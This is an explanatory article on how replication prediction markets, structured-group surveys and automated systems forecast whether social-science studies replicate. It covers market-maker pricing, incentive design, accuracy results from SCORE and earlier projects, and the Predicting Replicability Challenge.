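Traders may still have private evidence. Someone who tried to repeat the original experiment and failed has good reason to bet against it, and organisers want the price to reflect that evidence. This isn't answer leakage, because the new replication could turn out differently. Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009), in *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, compared three ways of releasing information to traders: to everyone at once, to individuals privately, or privately first and to everyone later. They found that the third combined the advantages of the other two.

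Replications that use existing data are harder to protect. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts for 100 claims from early papers on the pandemic. They scored the forecasts against 29 replications, 13 of which used existing data from a different source. A forecaster who found a suitable dataset could in principle have run the analysis before answering, even if the replication team kept its results secret.

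### How a program sets the price

In an ordinary market, a trader who wants to buy a share has to find someone willing to sell one. Replication markets are often too small for this to work well. On average, 65 people traded on each study in the market run by Holzmeister and colleagues, and only 16 on each COVID-19 claim. Organisers therefore use an *automated market maker*, a program that always offers to trade at a price it calculates. They also subsidise it, so traders as a group can profit by making the price more accurate.

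The usual formula is the *logarithmic market scoring rule*. Suppose traders have bought *y* "yes" shares, which pay one token if the study replicates, and *n* "no" shares, which pay one token if it does not. The program keeps track of a cost function:

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises *C*. The price of the next small fraction of a yes share is the rate at which *C* rises with *y*:

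price = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

The price of a no share is one minus the price of a yes share. The larger the constant *b*, the less each trade moves the price.

Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet. The price is 0.50, and *C* is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A trader buys 50 yes shares, which raises *C* to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.4. She pays the difference, 28.1 tokens, and the price moves to 0.62. If the study replicates, she receives 50 tokens, a profit of 21.9, and if it doesn't, she loses the 28.1 she paid.

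If she believes the study has a 62% chance of replicating, she should stop, because the next 50 shares would cost 33.9 tokens and pay back only 31 on average. A trader who cares only about her average winnings and has enough tokens should trade until the price equals her own probability estimate. If the study replicates, her profit is *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old one. Her profit therefore acts as a score for how much she improved on the previous forecast, and this score is proper in the same sense as the Brier score.

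The market is affordable because its subsidy is capped. The table shows what happens if traders buy only yes shares and the study then replicates.

| Yes shares sold | Tokens collected | Price of next share | Operator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.1 | 0.62 | 21.9 |
| 100 | 62.0 | 0.73 | 38.0 |
| 200 | 143.4 | 0.88 | 56.6 |
| 400 | 332.5 | 0.98 | 67.5 |

The operator has collected *C* − 69.3 tokens and owes *y*. Because *C* is always larger than *y*, the loss stays below 69.3 tokens however many shares traders buy. The same argument applies to "no" shares.

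Holzmeister and colleagues used this rule with *b* = 100 and a starting price of 0.50. Each trader began with 100 tokens and could have raised one study's price from 0.50 to 0.82 by spending them all on it. Traders who disagreed could then profit by pushing the price back down. *Predicting replicability* reports that the markets for four earlier replication projects also used the logarithmic rule. Chandrashekar and colleagues used a commercial platform, Cultivate Labs, but don't name its pricing rule.

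The limit of 69.3 tokens doesn't apply to every market with *b* = 100. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes markets that used base 2 instead of e, which raises the limit to 100 points. The limit also depends on the starting price. For the COVID-19 claims, this was 0.80 if the original p-value was at most 0.001, 0.40 if it was between 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.30 if it was higher. Under the formula above, an operator who starts a market at 0.80 could lose up to 160.9 tokens if the study fails. But an informed starting price saves the operator from paying traders for information that anyone can read in the original paper.

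Organisers must also decide which price to use as the forecast, since a single late trade can move the final price. Gordon and colleagues averaged the prices from the second half of the trading period, giving more weight to prices that lasted longer. In earlier markets, prices had mostly settled after about two days.

### Surveys and structured groups

Organisers can also ask people for probabilities and average the answers. In many of these projects, participants completed a survey of this kind before they could trade. They answered without seeing any prices, so one confident trader could not influence everyone else, but they couldn't learn from each other either. Holzmeister and colleagues paid nothing for accurate survey answers. Other organisers offer prizes for accuracy, which are hard to award when nobody will test most of the claims.

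The repliCATS project has people discuss each claim in a small group. Its procedure is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate", as *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* explains. Marcoci and colleagues describe how it worked for the COVID-19 claims:

1. **Estimate.** Groups of four to six people used a website where avatars hid their identities. Each person read about the claim and privately gave the lowest plausible probability that it would replicate, then the highest, then a best estimate, with reasons. Asking for the extremes first encourages people to think of reasons on both sides.
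2. **Discuss.** The website then showed each member the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and the group discussed them in a written chat.
3. **Estimate again.** Everyone gave a new set of three numbers, again in private, so nobody had to defend a change of mind or hold out against the group in public.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combined the second-round answers into one probability for the group.

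Undergraduates changed their estimates after discussion by about five percentage points more than experienced participants did, and the undergraduates then gave narrower ranges. The narrower ranges may mean they learned something from the discussion, or just that agreement made them more confident.

In repliCATS, experienced participants received a $200 grant for assessing ten claims, and students received course credit. Neither reward depended on accuracy, so repliCATS could give them out without waiting for replications. Participants also had no financial reason to withhold information, whereas traders do until they have placed their bets. The disadvantage is that participants received the same reward regardless of how carefully they answered.

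### Thousands of forecasts and few tests

SCORE, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, used both approaches on a large scale to rate the credibility of claims in the social and behavioural sciences. A team called Replication Markets ran surveys and markets for it on about 300 claims a month, and about 3,000 in total. *repliCATS-SCORE* contains the forecasts from five studies that repliCATS conducted for the programme.

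Gordon and colleagues expected SCORE to test about 5% of the claims. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* used only 37 high-powered replications to check forecasts for 3,000 papers, so most forecasts were never scored against a result.

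Random selection can keep honesty worthwhile in this situation. Suppose the organisers collect all the forecasts and then hold a lottery in which each claim has a probability *p* of being tested. Let *R* be the reward that a forecast would earn if a test were certain. The organisers pay *R*/*p* for a tested claim and nothing for an untested one, so the expected reward is

*p* × (*R*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *R*

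If *p* is 5%, a forecast that would have earned $1 earns $20 when the lottery picks its claim. Any forecast therefore has the same expected reward as it would if the organisers tested every claim, so under a proper scoring rule, forecasters still maximise their expected reward by reporting what they believe.

If the organisers didn't divide by *p*, such a rule would still reward honest forecasts more than dishonest ones, but the expected reward would be a twentieth as large, and few people would put much work into their forecasts. Dividing by *p* restores the average reward but makes individual earnings much less predictable. If each claim has a 5% chance of being tested, someone who forecasts ten claims has a 60% chance of earning nothing.

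The claims to be rerun also have to be chosen at random. In the COVID-19 project, research teams chose which claims to replicate according to their expertise and availability. Replication Markets cancelled bets on untested claims and scaled up the payoffs for the others. But a trader who could guess which claims would attract a team had reason to study those and neglect the rest.

A wrong value of *p* can do more damage in a market where traders don't get their tokens back for untested claims. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of replicating, and the organisers pay ten tokens per winning share because they expect to test one claim in ten. If the real chance of a test is one in 20, a "yes" share is worth 0.05 × 10 × 0.6, or 0.30 tokens, and a "no" share is worth 0.20. Buying "yes" shares makes sense only below 0.30, and buying "no" shares only when the "yes" price is above 0.80. Between those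 prices, traders have no reason to correct the price.

### Letting prices choose the tests

In a *decision market*, the forecasts help determine which studies the organisers test. In Center for Open Science's *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments* (2024), Felix Holzmeister presents this as a way to set research priorities. Organisers who want to find false claims could test the studies with the lowest prices. Those who want to learn the most from each replication could choose studies priced near 0.50, where the outcome is most uncertain.

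Such rules can discourage traders from correcting mistakes. Suppose the organisers will test only the 12 studies with the lowest prices, and a trader has good evidence that one of these, priced at 0.25, will replicate. If she buys enough shares to correct the price, the study leaves the bottom 12 and nobody tests it. She does better to leave the price alone, or to trade only on studies that seem certain to be chosen. Every study therefore needs some chance of being tested, whatever its final price.

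Holzmeister and colleagues did this with 41 experiments that other researchers had run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Before trading began, the organisers told traders that they would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random from the remaining 17.

| Final price | Studies | Chance of a test | Payout per winning share | Average payout |
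|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 12 | 100% | 1 token | 1 token |
| Middle | 17 | 2 in 17 | 8.5 tokens | 1 token |
| Lowest | 12 | 100% | 1 token | 1 token |

A winning share in either of the two randomly chosen studies paid 17/2 tokens, the inverse of each study's 2-in-17 chance of selection. Shares in the other 15 middle studies paid nothing. A winning share was therefore worth one token on average wherever the price ended up, so traders didn't need to guess which group a study would fall into.

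Even when payouts balance out on average, traders and the operator both face more risk. A cautious trader may prefer a certain token to a 12% chance of 8.5 tokens, and so give less attention to studies with middling prices. If traders hold 50 winning shares in a study that the lottery picks, the operator owes 425 tokens instead of 50, so its loss limit of 69.3 tokens holds only on average.

The organisers tested both extremes to learn whether prices could separate findings that replicate from findings that don't. This choice gave them the best chance of detecting a difference with 26 replications, and prices did separate the two groups to some extent. But only two replications came from the 17 studies in the middle, far too few to show whether findings priced near 0.50 replicate about half the time.

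### Rewards without a result

The Replication Markets project aimed to pay for good survey answers as soon as it had collected them, including answers about claims that nobody would test. It therefore used *surrogate scoring*. As Gordon and colleagues explain, this method scores each forecaster against a substitute for the missing result, constructed from other people's forecasts of the same claim. It uses the forecasts on all the claims to estimate how often such substitutes are wrong, and corrects the score for these errors.

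In the simplest case, the substitute has the same probability *e* of being wrong whether or not the study would replicate. Let *S* be the Brier score that a forecast would get if the substitute were right, and *T* the score if it were wrong. The corrected score is

((1 − *e*)*S* − *eT*) / (1 − 2*e*)

Suppose a forecaster gives a study a 90% chance of replicating, so her true Brier score would be 0.01 if it replicated and 0.81 if it failed. The substitute result is wrong 20% of the time. If it is a success, her corrected score is (0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.81)/0.6, or about −0.26, and if it is a failure, about 1.08. Both values are outside the 0-to-1 range of a real Brier score, but on average the corrected score equals the true one. If the study would replicate, the substitute is a success 80% of the time, so her corrected score averages 0.01. If the study would fail, it averages 0.81.

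This works only if the method estimates the error rate well and each forecaster's mistakes are independent of the others'. If most people overrate studies from famous laboratories, the substitutes will contain the same mistake, and a forecaster who knows better will get a poor score. Consensus ratings of protein models in CASP have the same weakness.

The prizes weakened the incentive further. For the COVID-19 claims, Replication Markets ranked the forecasters in each batch of ten claims and gave the top four $80, $40, $20 and $20. A forecaster who expects to finish just outside the top four may gain by exaggerating, because a bold forecast could win a prize and a very bad score earns no less than a mediocre one. The ranking also helped the organisers combine the forecasts, because they could include only those from people with high expected accuracy.

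### Predicting one person's judgement

Many questions can't be settled by repeating an experiment. *Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a project in which forecasters instead predicted the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in books. She chose ten claims from a history of industrial development in Western Europe and added an eleventh about the whole book's reliability. One of the ten was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did.

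Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of its accuracy. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. They earned more the further they beat the average forecast, and claims that were more important to the book's argument counted for more. A random number generator would later choose which claims she researched, so forecasters had a reason to work on every claim.

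The organisers point out that the same design could cover 100 claims even if she could judge only ten, provided they raised the rewards in proportion. Their trial was a weak test of this because she researched eight claims in six hours, most of the set, so forecasters could expect almost any claim to count. The trial doesn't show whether people would stay as careful if only one claim in ten, or one in 100, were likely to be judged.

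Information could also leak from the forecasters to the judge. Van Nostrand used their comments in her research to save time. The organisers removed predictions and general opinions from the comments but left in sources and facts, so a forecaster could still have steered her towards the predicted answer by mentioning only the facts that supported it. After reaching her own conclusions, she could read the full comments and change her mind, but she never did.

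The organisers also checked whether her judgements were stable. She researched two of the eight claims for another three hours each, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and judged them again. Her answers changed little, so the forecasters had a consistent target. But she could still have been wrong about the history, and a forecaster who shared her misconceptions would have scored better than one who knew the period well and disagreed with her.

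## How well do researchers predict which studies replicate?

Researchers who forecast whether studies will replicate have usually been right about two thirds to three quarters of the time, counting any probability above 50% as a prediction of success. That is better than chance, but a simple rule based only on the original p-value has done about as well. Each project has included few replications, so a difference of a few percentage points between two groups or methods is weak evidence that one predicts better.

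### Four early projects

Dreber and colleagues ran the first of these markets in 2012 and 2014, on 44 studies from three leading psychology journals. Just under 50 people traded each time, and each had $100 to bet. Teams finished 41 of the replications, and 16 succeeded. If a final price above 50% counts as a prediction that the study would replicate, the markets were right about 29 of the 41, or 71%.

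The market prices implied a hit rate of about that size, 69% across all the studies. If prices are accurate probabilities, 40% of studies priced at 0.60 should fail to replicate, and the market's predictions for those studies will be wrong.

Three similar projects followed. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 experiments from two top economics journals. *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (Forsell and colleagues, 2019) collected forecasts on 24 psychology findings that many laboratories were repeating together on large samples. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) repeated 21 experiments from those journals. If the first round of data showed no effect, the team collected enough additional data to have a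 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size.

*Predicting replicability* pools the four projects. The last column of the table below shows how many findings someone would have got right by always making the same bet, whichever bet turned out better. The bottom row is a more recent project, described further down.

| Project | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Same bet every time |
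|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 15 of 40 | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) | 25 (63%), failure |
| Economics | 11 of 18 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%), success |
| Many Labs 2 | 11 of 24 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) | 13 (54%), failure |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 13 of 21 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) | 13 (62%), success |
| All four | 50 of 103 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) | 53 (51%), failure |
| Classic findings (2026) | 16 of 28 | 18 (64%) | 18 (64%) | 16 (57%), success |

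The psychology row has 40 findings because one of the 41 had no survey forecast.

Forecasters were too optimistic. The average market price across the four projects was 0.63, while 49% of the findings replicated. Traders' predictions of failure were much more reliable than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, 28 did, while only 47 of the 72 they expected to succeed did. When traders lean towards optimism, a price below 0.50 is a sign of serious doubt. Some of the unexpected failures may have been real effects that the replication was too small to detect.

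### Two later tests

Holzmeister and colleagues used market prices to choose most of the studies to repeat. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated (83%), compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest (33%). Neither of the two studies picked at random from the middle replicated. The groups are small, so the first two rates are very uncertain and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (52% to 98% and 10% to 65%). A gap this large would still be unusual by chance (p = 0.036).

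This was an easier test than forecasting an ordinary set of studies, because traders had relatively firm views about 24 of the 26 replications. The market's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.188. Someone who knew in advance that 54% of the studies would replicate, and gave each one a 54% chance, would have scored 0.249.

The forecasts that Chandrashekar and colleagues collected on 28 classic findings were weaker. The market and the survey each got 18 right, two more than predicting success every time would have. The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24. Giving every study the overall replication rate as its forecast would have scored 0.245, so the survey contained hardly any information about which findings would replicate. Market prices barely correlated with outcomes in the first of the two rounds (0.08, 12 studies) but correlated fairly strongly in the second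 (0.56, 16 studies). With so few studies, chance could explain the difference.

### Betting on failure every time

In Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects that the psychology markets were less impressive than they looked. Dreber and colleagues had compared their 71% with a coin toss. But most of the studies failed, so a cynic who bet on failure every time would have been right 63% of the time, and the market was not significantly better than that. Schimmack also split the results by year. The 2012 market was right on 20 of 22 studies and the 2014 market on 10 of 19, about what a coin would manage. (His counts differ slightly from the published ones.)

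The cynic is right that 50% was too low a bar. But his rule of predicting that every study will fail works only where most studies do fail, and nobody knew beforehand that most would. The rule would have been right on 39% of the economics experiments and 38% of those from *Nature* and *Science*. Over all 103 findings, it is right 51% of the time, compared with 73% for the markets. Even someone who knew whether most studies in each project would replicate, and predicted that result for all of them, would have been right on only 62 findings, or 60%.

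The rule also can't rank studies, because it gives every finding the same chance of replicating. It can't help somebody with money for ten replications choose the ten most doubtful findings. As a reader pointed out in reply to Schimmack, such a forecast has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the replication rate. Market prices did rank studies. Their correlation with outcomes was 0.58 in the pooled data and positive in all four projects.

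For the economics experiments, though, the objection holds in reverse. Traders there were right exactly as often as someone who always predicted success.

Schimmack also proposes ignoring the market and trusting only results with an original p-value below 0.005, a rule that takes seconds to apply. In the pooled data, about 74% of findings at or below that threshold replicated, compared with 28% of those above it. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets.

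Camerer and colleagues had already noticed that in economics, the original p-values and sample sizes were more closely related to replication outcomes than the forecasts were. Traders could see the p-values too, so a market ought to predict at least as well as the p-value rule, and better if its traders know anything else useful. The prices do seem to contain extra information, since their correlation with outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the p-value categories. But this comparison favors prices, because a price can take any value and the rule only two.

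### Do markets beat surveys?

Markets have probably done slightly better than surveys of the same people. In the pooled data, markets were right about 73% of findings and surveys about 66%. *Predicting replicability* reports that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.29), but its test treats the two sets of forecasts as independent even though they cover the same findings. The published counts imply that the market and the survey disagreed on only 11 findings, and that the market was right on nine of them. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time.

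Absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, favors the markets more, but unlike the Brier score it can be improved by exaggerating forecasts, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages. It averaged 0.384 for markets and 0.423 for surveys, a highly significant difference. Replacing each survey average with the share of respondents who expected success also makes the forecasts more extreme, and it cuts the surveys' error to 0.39. By the Brier score, the markets did only slightly better in both later projects, with 0.188 against 0.202 for Holzmeister and colleagues and 0.22 against 0.24 for Chandrashekar and colleagues. Neither difference was significant.

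The order of the tasks may also bias the comparison. The survey came first, which may have favoured the market, because participants were considering each study for the second time when they traded and could see what others believed. But Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that people who know they are about to bet may take more care over the survey. They suggest randomising the order.

An organiser who only wants forecasts could reasonably run a survey instead of a market. Surveys cost less, and their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with market prices in the pooled data.

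### The SCORE forecasts

The SCORE programme produced by far the largest set of forecasts. It drew its claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to marketing, and released its main results in April 2026. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares how well Replication Markets and the repliCATS discussion groups predicted the outcomes of the 37 high-powered replications.

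| Median (range) | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Share of outcomes right | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

The ranges probably reflect different methods of combining many people's answers into one forecast. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset includes 38 such methods. For repliCATS, the choice of method made a difference of 19 points between the worst result and the best.

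The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the press release for the programme, gives higher success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, each by its best-performing metric. The same two figures are the tops of the ranges in the paper, but there repliCATS has 78% and Replication Markets has 76%. The medians are a better guide in any case, because a team that tries dozens of formulas on 37 outcomes is likely to find one that fits well by luck, and it couldn't have known beforehand which one.

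Even the medians are imprecise. If a method is right 70% of the time in the long run, its score on 37 studies has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 37) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points. Its score could easily fall anywhere between 55% and 85%. The gap between 73% and 68% amounts to about two studies, so it is no evidence that markets beat discussion. Suppose the two methods disagreed on one paper in five. Showing that a 5-point gap was real would then take more than 300 replications, and SCORE managed to repeat claims from only 164 papers.

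The evidence that both methods predict better than chance is much stronger. If about half of the 37 studies replicated, as in SCORE as a whole, an AUC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.08, which puts it roughly three standard errors above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

It is less clear whether the same accuracy holds for the other 2,963 papers, because SCORE's replications were not a random sample. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that the programme chose papers at random, but that teams then took on the ones they had the expertise and resources to replicate. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed ones. Studies that are easy to repeat may be easier or harder to forecast than those that are difficult to repeat, such as a field study that followed families for ten years.

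### Experts, beginners and lay people

There is little evidence that expertise helps people predict which studies will replicate. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to survey answers from people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a study, accuracy fell from 58% to 50%. Holzmeister and colleagues found no clear sign that forecasts were better for studies on which participants claimed more expertise.

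Marcoci and colleagues made the most direct comparison between experienced forecasters and beginners, using the COVID-19 claims. The experienced group were mostly doctoral students and researchers, who had published eight papers each on average. The beginners were undergraduates at one US university. On a 22-point quiz about statistics and research practices, the experienced group averaged 11.9 and the beginners 6.6. Replication Markets forecast the same claims. Of the 29 replications used for scoring, 19 succeeded.

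| Forecast | Right, out of 29 replications |
|---|---|
| "Will replicate" every time | 66% |
| Experienced participants, after discussion | 61% |
| Beginners, after discussion | 69% |
| Survey average | 72% |
| Final market price | 69% |
| Starting market price, set from the p-value | 76% |

The beginners did at least as well as people who knew far more about research. Both groups' forecasts correlated at most weakly with the outcomes, and nobody did much better than giving the same answer for every claim. The market's final prices did slightly worse than the starting prices its organisers had set by formula, though the difference was only two claims.

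These claims were unusually hard to judge. Marcoci and colleagues doubt that anyone was an expert on all of them, since the topics ranged from humour in Italy during lockdown to how severe the disease was in older Mexican adults. The pandemic also changed between the original studies and the replications. Experienced groups did much worse on the replications that used existing data (54%) than on those with newly collected data (72%). So their knowledge may have helped them predict the result of a close repeat of the original study, which is what the organisers had asked them to predict.

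Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers of the University of Amsterdam tested people with even less training. Social Science Space's *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication* (2020) covers their study. According to Marcoci and colleagues, 233 lay people and first-year psychology students predicted whether 27 studies from Many Labs 2 and the *Nature* and *Science* project would replicate. They were right 59% of the time when they read only a short description, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was.

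Researchers did better than lay participants on the two projects these studies came from. Their average survey answers correctly predicted the result for 34 of 45 findings, or 76%. If the lay figures describe people's separate answers, some of the researchers' lead may come from averaging, which cancels out individual mistakes. The lay participants also had help, because someone had already reduced each paper to a description they could understand.

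Experts have done badly on some closely related questions. Marcoci and colleagues cite a survey of experts on five cancer experiments in mice, none of which replicated. The experts were right about statistical significance in only 30% of cases, which is worse than chance. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes markets and surveys for another DARPA programme, in which researchers tested whether established theories held in new settings. On 22 such tests, the markets and the surveys were both right half the time. Being good at judging which published results will replicate evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting new results.

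### When the answer is noisy

A replication is a weaker ground truth than a good experimental structure in CASP, which closely matches the real protein. A replication can miss a real effect, and a well-run one can count as a success by one reasonable standard and a failure by another. Both problems limit how accurate any forecaster can look.

Published effects are often exaggerated, since a small study usually reaches significance only if luck makes its effect look large. In SCORE, the median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The stated power of a replication assumes that the original effect size was correct. A replication with 90% power to detect the original effect has only a 37% chance of success if the true effect is half as large.

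The table shows the best results a forecaster could expect if she knew for certain which effects were real. It assumes that half of the findings are real and that each of the others has a 2.5% chance of a false success.

| Power to detect the original effect | True size of real effects | Chance that a real effect replicates | Best accuracy | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | As reported | 90% | 94% | 0.94 |
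| 90% | Half as large | 37% | 80% | 0.77 |
| 99.6% | As reported | 99.6% | 99% | 0.99 |
| 99.6% | Half as large | 64% | 81% | 0.84 |

In the second row, the forecaster reaches 80% accuracy by predicting failure every time, even for effects she knows are real, because most of those replications will fail too. Only the AUC reflects her knowledge. The psychology and economics replications had about 90% power, so some of the forecasters' apparent mistakes there may have come from replications that missed real effects. The last two rows use the median power in SCORE, 99.6%, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

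Dreber and colleagues used market prices to estimate the probability that each published finding was true, before and after replication. The median was 56% before replication, 98% after a successful replication, and about 6% after a failed one. But one finding still had an 80% chance of being true after its replication failed.

Replications also differ unintentionally from the original studies. In one of the experiments from *Science*, participants had to remember a number while doing another task. The original authors did not answer requests for their materials, so the replication team reconstructed the experiment from the published description. After the replication failed, the original authors explained that they had given participants a new number for each word, whereas the replicators had used the same number throughout. Camerer and colleagues think it implausible that this difference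 changed the result, but they can't rule it out.

The choice of criterion matters even more. By the usual criterion, statistical significance, 49% of SCORE's 164 papers replicated, or 55% of its 274 claims if each claim counts equally. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applies thirteen criteria, and the success rate ranges from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data and testing whether the combined effect is significant. This test is lenient because it includes the original positive result. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect lies within the replication's confidence interval. A large replication has a narrow interval, so an exaggerated original estimate will usually fall outside it even if the effect is real.

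The criteria also disagree about individual studies. The median correlation between pairs of criteria was 0.51, and for some pairs it was as low as 0.20. A forecaster who predicted one criterion perfectly could therefore do poorly on another.

In the decision market, Holzmeister and colleagues judged replications by statistical significance, the usual criterion, and also by whether each effect fell within the range that the original study would lead one to expect. Nine of the 26 verdicts changed, so someone with a perfect record on the first criterion would have been right on only 17 studies, or 65%, by the second. The 12 highest-priced studies did better than the 12 lowest-priced on the first criterion but worse on the second, which six of them passed, compared with nine of the lowest-priced. This was partly because a small, imprecise original study is compatible with almost any result.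 The organisers had asked traders to bet on statistical significance, and predicting the other verdict would have required different prices.

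## Can automated systems predict replications whose outcomes are withheld?

A rule based on one p-value has predicted replications about as well as markets of researchers. A program that uses more of each paper might do better, and it could rate thousands of papers at little cost. Several teams reported good results from such programs, mostly on replications whose outcomes were already public. When organisers withheld the outcomes, most programs did worse. In the first round of the largest blind test, no team did better than it would have by giving every claim a 50% chance of replicating.

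### Early claims

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a program on 131 replications in psychology and economics, 56 of which had succeeded. They gave it statistics from each original study, such as the p-value, effect size and sample size, and other facts such as the paper's length and number of citations. The program was a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts studies by a series of questions, such as whether the sample was larger than some number, or whether the finding was about an interaction between two variables. Only 8 of the 41 interaction findings replicated, compared with 48 of the other 90 findings.

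The researchers estimated accuracy by *cross-validation*. They trained the program on four fifths of the studies, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with many different divisions of the studies. The program was right about 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting failure. The researchers had used the same held-out studies to choose among several kinds of program, and they warned that this could make the chosen one look more accurate than it was.

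They therefore registered forecasts for the 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before anyone had repeated them. The program got 71% right, with an AUC of 0.73, so its accuracy held up on results that did not exist when the forecasts were made. The prediction market got 86% right on the same studies. The program's forecasts of effect sizes held up less well, explaining 19% of the variation in cross-validation but only 7% in the later test.

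*A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes a market in which bots buy shares in whether a paper will replicate, based on 41 features of the paper. During training, the system deletes bots that lose money and makes slightly altered copies of those that profit. In cross-validation on 192 papers with known outcomes, the market made predictions for only 68 (35%), because bots don't trade on a paper unless it resembles one from training. It was right on 89% of those 68. Tossing a coin for the other 124 would have given an overall accuracy of about 64%.

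Other researchers trained a program on the text of 388 replicated studies and used it to rate more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found that the training data contained some papers more than once. If one copy is in the training set and another in the test set, a program can match the copies instead of predicting whether the finding replicates. They also found that the ratings correlated with language style, which doesn't determine whether a finding is true. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* adds that authors could easily change such features if funders or journals started to use the ratings. Even a program that had passed a blind test might then stop predicting accurately.

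The SCORE programme funded three machine systems alongside its human forecasts. According to the Center for Open Science, teams led by Pennsylvania State University, the company TwoSix Technologies and the University of Southern California built them. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not. The teams had designed the systems to predict experts' judgements of claims, and had only a limited set of replication outcomes to check them against. But the experts' forecasts had a median AUC of 0.76, so a system that imitated them closely should have separated the claims to some extent.

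### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition for predicting replications with automated methods of any kind, including language models. It gave teams hundreds of outcomes from earlier replications for training, then a list of new claims whose outcomes it withheld. For each claim, teams received details of the article, the result chosen for replication and, where available, its effect size and p-value (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). They could also read the full papers. One claim was that people feel more pressed for time when they perceive more conflict between their goals (p = 0.006). Teams then submitted the probability that each claim would replicate.

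The first two rounds used SCORE replications whose results were not yet public. These rounds were retrospective, since some people already knew the results, and hundreds of researchers had contributed to SCORE. Round 1 shows no sign of a leak, because nobody did well in it. SCORE published its results in April 2026, and round 3, which opened later that month, used replications from a separate project on health behaviour. Teams made forecasts for 46 claims from that project, but the organisers could score only the 41 with completed replications, so some of the experiments may still have been running during the forecasting.

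Each team could submit up to three sets of forecasts per round, and the organisers awarded prizes on the best set. The published team scores therefore slightly overstate the teams' accuracy, a problem CASP avoids by having teams number their models. Even with this advantage, none of the 30 sets that ten teams submitted in round 1 scored below 0.25, the Brier score for saying 50% every time (lower is better). All ten teams did beat random numbers between 0 and 1, which would score about 0.33 on average.

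| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts due | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Source of outcomes | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour project |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Top-rated fifth that replicated | 4 points above bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
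| Bottom-rated fifth that replicated | | 33% | 29% |

Before round 2, the organisers gave teams the outcomes from round 1 as extra training data. All 15 teams then beat 0.25 with their best set. The organisers' preprint, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, says that "nearly all" models did so, probably because it counts every set submitted. The median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The preprint reports that the top models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict these claims, depending on the claims compared.

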